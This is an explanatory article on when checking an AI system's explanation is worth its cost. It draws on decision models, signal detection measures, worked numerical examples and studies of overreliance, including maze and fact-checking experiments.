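# When checking an AI explanation costs as much as working it out yourself

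## What checking an AI explanation involves

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can explain a formula, a court ruling or a piece of code within seconds. Anyone who wants to act on the explanation or learn from it then has to decide whether to believe it. That decision takes time and knowledge, and researchers in computing, law and education disagree about how much benefit remains after the time and effort of checking.

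Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots on tasks from their own work. One of them, a doctoral student in finance with less than a year on the topic, asked ChatGPT for an example to help understand a formula. The student did not trust the chatbot's arithmetic and recomputed the values in a programming environment. Recomputing shows whether the numbers follow from the formula, but not whether the formula suits the purpose or whether the accompanying text correctly describes what it does. To check those, the student would need a textbook, a supervisor or more knowledge of finance. Faced with a wordy answer, the same student decided to ask a professor, and then turned to Google.

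### Two kinds of AI explanation

An AI explanation is a text or other artefact, produced by an AI system, that describes how or why something is so or justifies an answer the system gives. An account of a subject, such as what a regression coefficient measures, is right if it describes the subject accurately. A justification accompanies an answer, as when a system labels a scan as showing a tumour and gives reasons. A reader can ask whether those reasons support the label and whether they actually produced it.

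Researchers call that last property faithfulness. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, uses the term for how well an explanation reflects the way the model computed its result, whether or not the explanation is convincing or correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that chatbots' justifications of their own answers are faithful. A model writes the justification by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process, and asking for reasons can change the answer.

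For a reader deciding whether to accept a single answer, checking means determining whether that answer is correct, which Fok and Weld (2023) call verification in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an unfaithful justification is enough if it lets the reader establish that the answer is correct, while a faithful one, such as a complete list of a large model's numerical weights, may be useless for this purpose. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to debug the system or predict where it will fail.

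A single reply often contains both kinds of explanation. If a user asks a chatbot which statistical test suits a data set, it will name a test, defend the choice and explain how the test works.

### Costs and error rates

Production cost is the time and effort a given person would need to work out the explanation without the AI. Checking cost is the time and effort that person needs to find out whether the AI's explanation is right. Both depend on the reader as well as the text. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief reply may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to check. They also note that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days. Ma (2026) observes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that every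 new reader who needs to verify a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument again.

What people check depends on the task as much as on the person. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also observed a doctoral student in data visualisation who noticed that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model. She let the error pass because it did not affect what she wanted, but she did check where the data came from, because her aim was to understand the dataset.

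A checking cost also means little until one knows how good a check it bought. Two rates describe that. The catch rate is the share of wrong explanations that a checker rejects; the false alarm rate is the share of correct explanations that the checker wrongly rejects. Both are necessary, because a reader who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the same point about examinations: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. The paper applies a measure from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how well people tell a signal from noise:

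$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means the checker rejects correct and wrong explanations equally often. Suppose one reader rejects 80% of wrong explanations and 20% of correct ones, and another rejects 95% and 60%. The second reader catches more errors because she is readier to reject, but she is somewhat worse at telling correct explanations from wrong ones, with a $d'$ of about 1.4 against the first reader's 1.7. Which reader does better depends on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a correct explanation.

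Catch rates also depend on effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system, and it treats the cost of doing the task, the cost of checking the output and the worker's ability to detect errors separately. In one version of the model, a worker who spends effort $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a share $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$ of the errors, where $\alpha$ is the worker's ability. At full effort, a worker with $\alpha = 1$ catches 63% and a worker with $\alpha = 3$ catches 95%. These values are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms, but it shows that the effort a person needs for checking depends on the share of errors they want to catch. Each further step tends to take more effort than the last, because a first look finds the salient errors and a deeper check requires recomputation, outside sources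 or a specialist.

### What a check has to find

According to Ma, someone verifying scientific work has to identify its central claims, find the evidence for each, work out the stated and unstated assumptions, and check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods fit the question. Different errors show up at different steps.

A reader might ask a chatbot to explain the statistics in a medical paper that compares blood pressure in two groups of patients. The explanation might include the claim that the confidence interval for the difference, 1.2 to 3.4, includes zero. A careful reader can see that this is wrong without looking anything up, because both ends of the interval are above zero.

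Other errors show up only when a reader compares the explanation with its source. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers who used ChatGPT on interdisciplinary projects. One of them used Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for long reports with citations, and noticed that its summary credited a real paper with a finding the paper does not contain. The citation looks normal, so a reader has to know the paper or open it to notice the error.

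Omissions are even harder to catch. Suppose the chatbot says only true things about the medical paper's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, but leaves out that this form of the test assumes independent measurements. If the medical team took five readings from each patient and counted them as five separate patients, the test does not apply. A reader who checks each line of the explanation against a textbook will find nothing false. To notice the omission, the reader has to know or find out what a complete explanation would include.

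### What does not count as checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues note that an error that does not look suspicious may then go unchecked.

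How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. Format alone can make a text seem plausible. One participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues was reassured by references in academic format ("I like the look of that"), and another, working on a psychology question, admitted accepting information if it sounded plausible. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of 153 Reddit accounts by people who took legal advice from AI, found that a minority described verifying it. The study concludes that the rest acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. A post that doesn't mention checking is weak evidence that the writer didn't check, but the posts do show what people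 thought worth mentioning.

Unlike plausibility, trust in a source can be well founded. Fok and Weld hold that deferring to a system can be the correct policy when its track record, the observed share of its past statements that turned out right, is better than one's own. But a track record gives only the odds that an explanation is right, and checking requires examining the explanation itself. People easily substitute trust for checking. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a data scientist who confirmed one quotation against its source and then left the next two unchecked. One of the survey's respondents trusted AI because "it has access to the entire internet". Often, too, nobody has measured the relevant track record. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who drafts a court filing with AI and has no evidence of where this tool tends to fail on this task, so she must verify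 everything or carry a significant risk. Trust can lead as readily as plausibility to overreliance, which is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

Working the whole thing out again goes beyond checking and becomes production. It may reveal a mistake, but the AI has then saved the reader no work. Fok and Weld make this point about people who see through a faulty explanation and must solve the problem from scratch. Redoing the work can also leave the explanation untested, because someone who reaches the same answer by another route has confirmed only the answer. The line between checking and production is blurred, since Huang and colleagues place independent recomputation at the laborious end of checking. Redoing part of the work to test the rest still counts as a check, as when the finance student recomputed one example without deriving the formula.

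### The argument that AI explanations help only those who already know

Some of the people whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed said that having to check the output defeats the purpose of using AI. A more general argument stands behind that complaint:

1. An AI explanation is worth having only if its user can check it.
2. Checking the explanation costs its user as much as producing it.
3. Only someone able to produce the explanation can check it.

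Therefore AI explanations help only people who already know the subject.

Others have published claims similar to each premise, mostly more cautious ones. Fok and Weld defend something close to premise 1, but only for individual cases in which an AI system advises and a person decides. They allow that explanations may have other uses, such as debugging a model or discovering new knowledge.

Premise 2 resembles a thesis about legal practice in Yuvaraj's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). According to Law Journal Newsletters (2026), the thesis is that as AI makes work more efficient, the need for manual verification grows correspondingly, so the net value may be negligible in many legal contexts. The newsletter adds that low-stakes tasks need little verification and core legal work needs a lot, a distinction that premise 2 does not make.

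The plainest statement of premise 3 comes from Furze (2024), whose essay on AI in education, *Expertise Not Included*, argues that people must already be experts in a topic to get the most out of AI as a learning tool. Hayati and colleagues found a milder form of the problem, which they named the expertise paradox. Of the 15 researchers they studied, 12 felt highly confident in their main field and only four in their second. The researchers valued AI most in their second field, where they were least equipped to verify its output.

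The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, provided that being able to produce the explanation is the same as already knowing the subject. That is not obvious, because many people with a free month and a library could work out an explanation of something they do not know today. Premise 2 is a reason to believe premise 3. If checking an explanation takes a beginner as much work as producing it, that work includes learning the subject, and whoever has done it is no longer a beginner. Taken literally, though, premise 2 applies to experts too. An expert who spends as long checking an explanation as producing it saves no time either, so the argument would imply that AI explanations help hardly anyone, which may be a stronger conclusion than its defenders want.

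To refute premise 1, one would have to show that people who cannot check an explanation still end up better off with it than similar people do without it, after subtracting the harm from errors they miss. This might happen because the source has a strong track record or because a mistake would do little harm. User satisfaction would not be enough evidence. Hayati and colleagues asked participants to rate whether ChatGPT had advanced their goals, and they state that such ratings do not measure accuracy.

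Refuting Premise 2 requires comparing how long the same people, or similar ones, take to produce some explanations and to check others of the same difficulty. Checking would have to take clearly less time at an acceptable catch rate and false alarm rate, so a one-minute skim that misses half the errors would not count. Because the premise allows no exceptions, one solid case would refute it as stated. Its defenders could retreat to the claim that checking usually takes as long as producing, and the dispute would then be about how often adequate checking is faster.

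Premise 3 fails if people who cannot produce an explanation can still tell right ones from wrong ones, with a $d'$ above zero by a useful margin. Psychologists who study group problem-solving have long treated producing an answer and recognising a correct one as separate abilities. Fok and Weld cite Laughlin and Adamopoulos's conditions for a group to settle on a demonstrably correct answer. One is that members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a newcomer, someone with little or no prior knowledge of the subject, meets that condition when a fluent chatbot proposes the solution. The result may well differ by type of error. A newcomer who spots the misread confidence interval could still miss the t-test's unstated assumption, in which case premise 3 would be false for contradictions but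 true for omissions.

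## When checking is worth its cost

A person who receives an AI explanation can check it, accept it unchecked, or ignore it and work the matter out alone. Checking is worthwhile only when it is better than both alternatives. In the argument that AI explanations help only people who already know the subject, the first premise rules out accepting the explanation unchecked, which leaves only a comparison between checking it and working the matter out alone. Assigning numbers to all three options shows that accepting the explanation is sometimes best, and that checking can even make the result worse.

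### Three options and what they cost

Huang and colleagues built their model around these three options. A worker who hands a task to the AI and checks the output redoes whatever she rejects. Applied to explanations, the task is to end up with a correct one. Let $a$ be the chance that the AI's explanation is right, $w$ the chance that the person would get it right alone, and $c$ the catch rate. $P$ is the production cost and $V$ the checking cost, both in minutes, and the AI's own running time counts as zero. If the person hands over a share $d$ of such tasks, the model gives

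$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,w + d\,[a + (1-a)\,c\,w]$$

$$\text{time} = (1-d)\,P + d\,[V + (1-a)\,c\,P]$$

The last product in each line covers the errors the person catches. After catching one, she has to redo the work, which takes $P$ minutes and succeeds with probability $w$.

The false alarms that this model omits enter through their rate, $f$. For someone who hands over everything and checks it,

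$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-f) + a\,f\,w + (1-a)\,c\,w$$

$$\text{time} = V + [a\,f + (1-a)\,c]\,P$$

Each false alarm costs the full production time, and with probability $1-w$ the person replaces a correct explanation with a wrong one.

Accuracy and time still need a common scale. Huang and colleagues give the worker a benefit for a right result and a loss for a wrong one, and subtract the cost of the work. Only the sum of benefit and loss affects her choice among the three options. Call it $B$, the gap between being right and being wrong, measured in minutes of her time. If $B$ is 600, being right is worth ten hours' work more than being wrong. The net value of an AI explanation, compared with working alone, is then

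$$\text{net value} = B\,(\text{accuracy} - w) + (P - \text{time})$$

### An expert and a newcomer

Suppose an expert needs an hour to work out an explanation and gets it right 80% of the time. Checking an AI explanation takes her 15 minutes, and she catches 70% of the wrong ones. A newcomer needs two hours to work out an explanation and gets it right 30% of the time. Checking one takes him half an hour, and he catches 15% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The figures are illustrative. The table shows the results for two AI systems, one right 90% of the time and the other right half the time.

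| Option | Accuracy, $a$ = 0.9 | Minutes, $a$ = 0.9 | Accuracy, $a$ = 0.5 | Minutes, $a$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone accepts unchecked | 90% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Expert works alone | 80% | 60 | 80% | 60 |
| Expert checks, no false alarms | 95.6% | 19.2 | 78% | 36 |
| Expert checks, 20% false alarms | 92% | 30 | 76% | 42 |
| Expert checks for 60 minutes, no false alarms | 95.6% | 64.2 | 78% | 81 |
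| Newcomer works alone | 30% | 120 | 30% | 120 |
| Newcomer checks | 87.3% | 37.2 | 50.5% | 42 |

With the better AI system and no false alarms, the expert is more accurate and faster when she checks the explanation than when she works alone. Compared with accepting the AI's answer unchecked, checking adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy and takes 19.2 minutes longer, so it is worthwhile only if $B$ exceeds about 343 minutes, or nearly six hours. If she also rejects a fifth of the correct explanations, checking adds two points and takes 30 minutes longer, and $B$ has to exceed 25 hours, more than four times the earlier threshold.

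Premise 2 of the argument, that checking takes as much work as producing, corresponds to the row in which the expert's check takes an hour. She then spends 64.2 minutes, about four more than she would alone, so only better accuracy can justify using the AI. With the better system, her accuracy is 15.6 points higher than it would be alone, so the explanation can be worth having even when the premise is true. But nearly two thirds of that gain comes from the AI being right more often than she is, and she could get that part by accepting its answer unchecked. The hour's check is better than accepting unchecked only if $B$ exceeds 19 hours, which is plausible for the core legal work in Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox but implausible for most everyday questions. With the worse system, the hour's check leaves her less accurate than she would be alone and takes 21 minutes longer.

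Because the person must redo the explanations she rejects, checking saves time only if the checking time $V$ is less than the production time $P$ multiplied by the share of explanations she accepts. In the case with 20% false alarms and the better system, an expert rejects a quarter of the explanations. If producing one herself takes an hour, she saves time only if each check takes less than 45 minutes.

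The newcomer's check lowers his accuracy. Out of 1,000 explanations from the better system, 900 are correct. He wrongly rejects 45 of these and recovers only 13 or 14 by his own work. Of the 100 wrong ones he catches 15 and repairs four or five. He has spent 37 minutes per explanation to fall from 90% to about 87%. In general, checking raises accuracy above plain acceptance only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-w}{w}$$

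The newcomer catches wrong explanations at three times the rate at which he rejects correct ones. When $a$ is 0.9, he would need a ratio of 21 for checking to help. When $a$ is 0.5, a ratio of 2.3 is enough, so checking does help him, but it takes 42 minutes and adds only half a percentage point to his accuracy. With the better system, he would reach only 93% even if he caught every error and raised no false alarms, because he can repair only three in ten of the errors he finds.

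Even the expert's check starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 93% of the time, if she catches 70% of its errors and flags 20% of its correct answers. A check that was worth making on last year's system may therefore lower accuracy on a more reliable system this year.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports such a reversal in an online experiment. In it, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. They saw an estimate by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of the probability that the statement was true, and they could search the web. When the estimate was 50%, so that following the AI was no better than tossing a coin, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by accepting the AI's verdict. In a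 second round, participants who judged every statement with the AI's estimate in view were right 72.3% of the time. Accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and leaving the rest to people who saw its estimate raised accuracy to 74.9%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would still beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on about 14% of the statements, but by so little that their help would add almost nothing overall. The participants judged statements that came with a probability but no explanation. An explanation gives a checker more to work with, but also more that could mislead them.

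### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

The equations above are linear in $d$, the share of tasks handed over. Each task brings the same gain or loss as the one before, so if handing over one task benefits the worker, handing over all of them benefits her most. Huang and colleagues prove that there are therefore three regions, in which the worker does best to do everything by hand, hand over everything without checking it, or hand over everything and check it. Which region she falls into depends on how efficiently she works and how well she checks. At some of the borders between these regions, a tiny difference in ability changes her behaviour completely.

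In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and she values a right answer over a wrong one at 14 units of effort. Accepting the AI's output unchecked loses her accuracy worth 1.4 units but saves her the effort of doing the task. Among workers too poor at checking to bother with it, one who needs 1.35 units of effort for the task does it all by hand, while one who needs 1.45 accepts all of the AI's output, so a difference of about 7% in effort needed leads to a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy.

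Being slightly better at checking can make a worker's results worse. Suppose workers need 1.25 units of effort to do the task themselves and one unit for the most thorough check. By the formulas in the example, someone who would catch 33% of the errors with a full check still works by hand and is right 75% of the time. Someone who would catch 34% hands everything to the AI, checks with a little more than half the effort of a full check, catches about 23% of the errors and is right 71% of the time. This choice makes sense for her because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses. But whoever relies on her work bears the loss of accuracy, and in the example her employer has almost twice as much at stake as she does.

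A better AI system can also make a worker less accurate. If the system's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who checks poorly and needs one unit of effort to do the task by hand starts accepting its answers unchecked, and her accuracy drops from 75% to 70%. A worker who checks poorly and has no time to do the task by hand is also likely to accept the answers unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow. It argues that the cost of automating a task is falling, while the cost of verifying the result rises with the scarcity of expertise and the delay before errors show. For some tasks, verification therefore stops being economical although it remains technically possible.

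The switches are abrupt partly because of the assumption that every task is alike. Huang and colleagues show that they become gradual if relying on the AI grows more burdensome as one hands over more of the work. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also blurs the borders, but the three regions remain under both changes. The paper has little evidence on whether real workers behave this way.

Its one worked case with real data concerns a single clinician reading 38 X-rays, where success meant matching an expert panel on all 14 possible findings. The clinician was right on 44.7% of the cases alone, the AI on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%, which implies a catch rate of about 9%. The recorded time per case was longer with the AI than without it. It appears shorter, at 116.8 seconds compared with 172.5 without the AI, only after Huang and colleagues subtract an allowance for reading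 the output and entering data. They also excluded the 4.9% of cases that were false alarms, in which a clinician overrode a correct AI answer. The exercise shows how one could estimate the model's quantities, but it is weak evidence that the AI saved this clinician time.

### When easier advice leads to worse decisions

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that making an explanation easier to understand can lead to worse decisions. In their model, a person receives AI advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. They measure the quality of a decision by the payoff of the final action, without subtracting that effort.

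One example concerns a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10% chance of being a severe case, for whom treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance of being a mild case, for whom it is worth 1. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment is harmful and worth −3. Withholding treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor finds some tests worth running. The decisions that follow are worth 0.364 on average, and the testing costs 0.244.

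Now an AI system shows her, with perfect reliability, whether the case is severe. If it is, she treats. If it isn't, the odds are two to one that treatment would harm the patient, so she withholds it and no longer finds further tests worth the effort. The value of her decisions falls 17.6%, to 0.300, because she misses the mild cases that her own tests would sometimes have found. Her patients are worse off on average, although she is better off after subtracting effort, at 0.300 compared with 0.120 before.

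Chen and colleagues then account for the effort of working out what the advice means. If that takes more effort than finding out the same things directly, the person leaves the advice unread and investigates for herself. If it takes no effort, she reads the advice, stops investigating and may make a worse decision. Between these extremes, she may learn only a little from the advice and still not investigate, which leaves her badly informed.

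This result concerns making advice easier to understand, which is different from making it easier to check. A chatbot that rewrites a dense explanation in plain words makes it easier to read but may leave $V$ unchanged. The result proves that the harm is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. When only two states of the world are possible, advice in this model never lowers the quality of the decision. The harm therefore doesn't arise for a reader who only wants to know whether one statement is true, but it may for one choosing among several diagnoses or causes.

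The first half of the mechanism, reduced effort, appeared in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Showing participants the AI's estimates reduced their effort by 9% to 11%, depending on the measure. They spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The quality of their own information hardly suffered, though, so the second half, the damage to decisions, was small in that setting.

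### What the model leaves out

In the model by Huang and colleagues every task ends in a result that is right or wrong. Someone who reads an explanation can also leave the question open, and that changes the calculation. Suppose an open question is worth nothing, a correct belief brings a benefit $b$, and a false belief does harm $\ell$. Accepting an unchecked explanation then beats leaving the question open only if

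$$a > \frac{\ell}{b+\ell}$$

If a false belief does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting an AI's explanations is better than believing nothing only when the AI is right more than 75% of the time. A newcomer who is right 30% of the time alone would be more accurate accepting explanations from an AI that is right 50% of the time, but would still do better to believe nothing.

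The option to drop an explanation also makes checking more useful to people who cannot produce one themselves. In the original model, a person with $w$ at zero gains nothing from spotting an error, since she can't repair it. If she can drop the explanation instead, spotting the error is enough. Suppose she has the expert's catch rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 20%, she uses the system that is right half the time, and harm and benefit are equal. Accepting everything brings her nothing on average. Checking, and leaving open whatever she rejects, brings her a quarter of $b$ per explanation, before subtracting the effort of checking. So premise 3, that only someone able to produce an explanation can check it, matters more than the original model can show. Huang and colleagues also restrict their analysis to people for whom working alone is worth the effort, which excludes many newcomers.

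People don't readily leave a question open once an answer is in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was nearly always wrong. In the first two experiments, the share of questions left open fell from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3% when participants could consult the AI. Without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, while average confidence, measured in one experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

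Some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for leaving the question open. In the experiment that reminded them of these payoffs before every question, those without AI left 41% open, got 27% right and lost an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI left 8% open, got 16% right and lost about six cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by leaving every question open. Because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI gets wrong, the size of the loss is a poor guide to ordinary use. They note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

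Another assumption is that a person who redoes the work succeeds at her usual rate on the questions the AI got wrong. Those questions may well be hard for people too. If the expert gets 50% of them right instead of 80%, her accuracy after checking the better system, with no false alarms, falls from 95.6% to 93.5%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people misjudge how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. A reader who learned a subject from the same websites as the chatbot may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

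The hardest assumption to meet is that the person knows $a$. Suppose the AI in Huang and colleagues' main example is right 65% of the time, but the worker believes it is right 70% of the time. A poor checker who needs one unit of effort for the task then accepts every answer and is right 65% of the time, although she would have been right 75% of the time by hand. If she underrates the AI, she may keep doing work that she would have done better to hand over. People can also misjudge $w$. The participants in the fact-checking experiment knew how reliable each AI estimate was, and when they weighed it wrongly, it was mostly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

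People who check badly learn little about $a$ from experience. The newcomer in the worked example accepts 94% of the explanations from the system that is right 90% of the time, and 90% of those from the system that is right half the time. If he judges the two systems by how often their explanations pass his checks, they will look almost equally good to him.

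## Why some explanations are cheap to check and others are not

The expert in the worked example needs an hour to produce an explanation and 15 minutes to check one. The real gap is much wider for some questions and almost nonexistent for others. Its size depends on what the question asks and what the explanation includes.

### Certificates

The widest gaps come from computer science, where a certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer much faster than they could find it. Graph colouring is a standard example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the question is whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 50 points there are $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, ways to assign the colours. Good methods skip most of these, but on hard graphs their running time still grows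 exponentially with the number of points. Someone checking a finished colouring only has to see whether the two ends of each line differ, which takes 120 checks for a graph with 120 lines. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the colouring.

Fok and Weld compare useful AI explanations to such certificates. In their example, an AI system answers that a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and draws the path. Solving the maze may mean exploring every dead end, whereas checking the drawing means following one line and looking for walls. (Computers solve mazes easily, so the comparison with graph colouring holds only for people.)

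A certificate often supports one answer but not the opposite one. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another path, as Fok and Weld point out. To show that no path exists in a maze on flat paper, the AI could point to an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit. In graph colouring, four points with lines between every pair prove that three colours are too few, but many graphs need a fourth colour without containing such a group, and computer scientists generally expect that some of them have no short certificate proving they need it.

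A small change to the question can also make a certificate useless. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that a drawn path to one exit would no longer help, while drawings of the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, the reader could only compare the lengths of the drawn paths and would have to trust that each is the shortest to its exit.

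### Does an explanation help only if it allows verification?

Fok and Weld argue that an AI explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They judge improvement by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

They illustrate the benefit with an AI system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery and Blake accept the correct answers and work out the rest themselves, which raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. So even a poor AI system can raise accuracy if its correct answers are easy to recognise. But it would rarely save time. Avery and Blake still do nine tasks out of ten themselves, so they save time only if checking an answer takes less than a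 tenth as long as working one out.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld show this with two examples that both use highlighted text. In the first, an AI system is asked where Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, the system is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The highlighted words are in the review, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

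As evidence, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 published experimental results, noting whether the explanations enabled verification and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than either the person or the AI alone. They mark five results as enabling verification, and only these five show clear complementary performance. The tasks in these five were quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered with an interactive AI. In three other results the team also did better than either alone, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The remaining 21 show neither verification nor complementary performance.

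Someone who picked five of the 29 rows at random would hit exactly those five about once in 119,000 attempts. But Fok and Weld sorted the rows themselves, knowing how the experiments had turned out, and they give no rule that a second person could apply without knowing the outcomes. Two rows show how much the sorting depends on judgment. Both concern multiple-choice questions about long texts, and in both the AI gave its reasons in words. In an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the reasons didn't help, and Fok and Weld marked them as not enabling verification. In one by Bowman and colleagues, people could question the AI, and person and AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld marked those reasons as enabling verification. Follow-up questions may well make an answer easier to verify, but before seeing the result, one could have argued just as plausibly that a long conversation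 with a fluent AI would make its errors harder to notice.

The tasks in the table differ as much as the explanations do. Many of the 21 failures involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that chance affects such outcomes. No explanation could have let anyone confirm those answers at the time. The successes all involve questions with a fixed answer that a person could find. The table therefore can't show whether the explanations or the questions made the difference. Finding out would require changing the explanation while keeping the task the same.

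### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 online workers had to say which of a maze's four exits its starting point led to. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Six people tried the mazes beforehand. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved.

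The researchers simulated the AI and made exactly 80% of its answers right, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). Participants earned four dollars for 20 minutes, with bonuses only in the last two studies, and got no feedback on their answers after a training phase. The researchers measured overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted, which equals 100% minus the catch rate. Someone choosing exits at random would score 25%.

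The table gives the main estimates. A positive number means the first condition in the comparison produced less overreliance than the second. The 95% credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model.

| Study | Maze size | Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 10 | Highlighted path or answer only | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
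| 1 | 25 × 25 | Highlighted path or answer only | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | 50 × 50 | Highlighted path or answer only | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | 25 × 25 | Highlighted path or written moves | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | 50 × 50 | Highlighted path or written moves | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | 50 × 50 | Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | 50 × 50 | Highlighted path or answer only | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

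Vasconcelos and colleagues do not give a unit for these estimates. They are too large to be differences between proportions and are probably log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the hardest mazes were 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. For example, if half the participants accepted a wrong answer without the path, about 15% would accept it with the path.

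Study 1 showed a clear reduction only in the hardest mazes. The researchers had also predicted one in the medium mazes, where the estimate is in the predicted direction but its interval includes zero. They had predicted that the path would make no difference in the easy mazes, and they count that prediction as confirmed. But the interval for the easy mazes is even wider than the one for the medium mazes, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. In the hardest mazes, participants who saw the highlighted path were also more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, which suggests that they were telling right answers from wrong ones and had not merely become more suspicious. To count as complementary performance in Fok and Weld's table, their accuracy would also have to exceed that of people alone and the AI alone, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

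Study 2 is the most informative about the effort of checking because it compares two explanations that contain the same information, a list of written moves and a highlighted path. A computer could use either equally well to verify the answer. But people accepted far more wrong answers with the written moves than with the highlighted path, and the written moves were no better than no explanation. According to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a summary of the research by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, following the moves was as complex as solving the maze. One weakness is that participants were not randomly assigned to a format. The researchers recruited 170 new people for the written moves and reused the Study 1 participants for the highlighted path.

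In the exploratory Study 3, the researchers changed the highlighting so that errors in the hardest mazes were even easier to see. For 16 participants the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue after crossing one. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but the group was small and each person saw only three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could easily be above zero. Software that can turn a path blue where it crosses a wall has also already found the error, so it could have withheld the answer instead.

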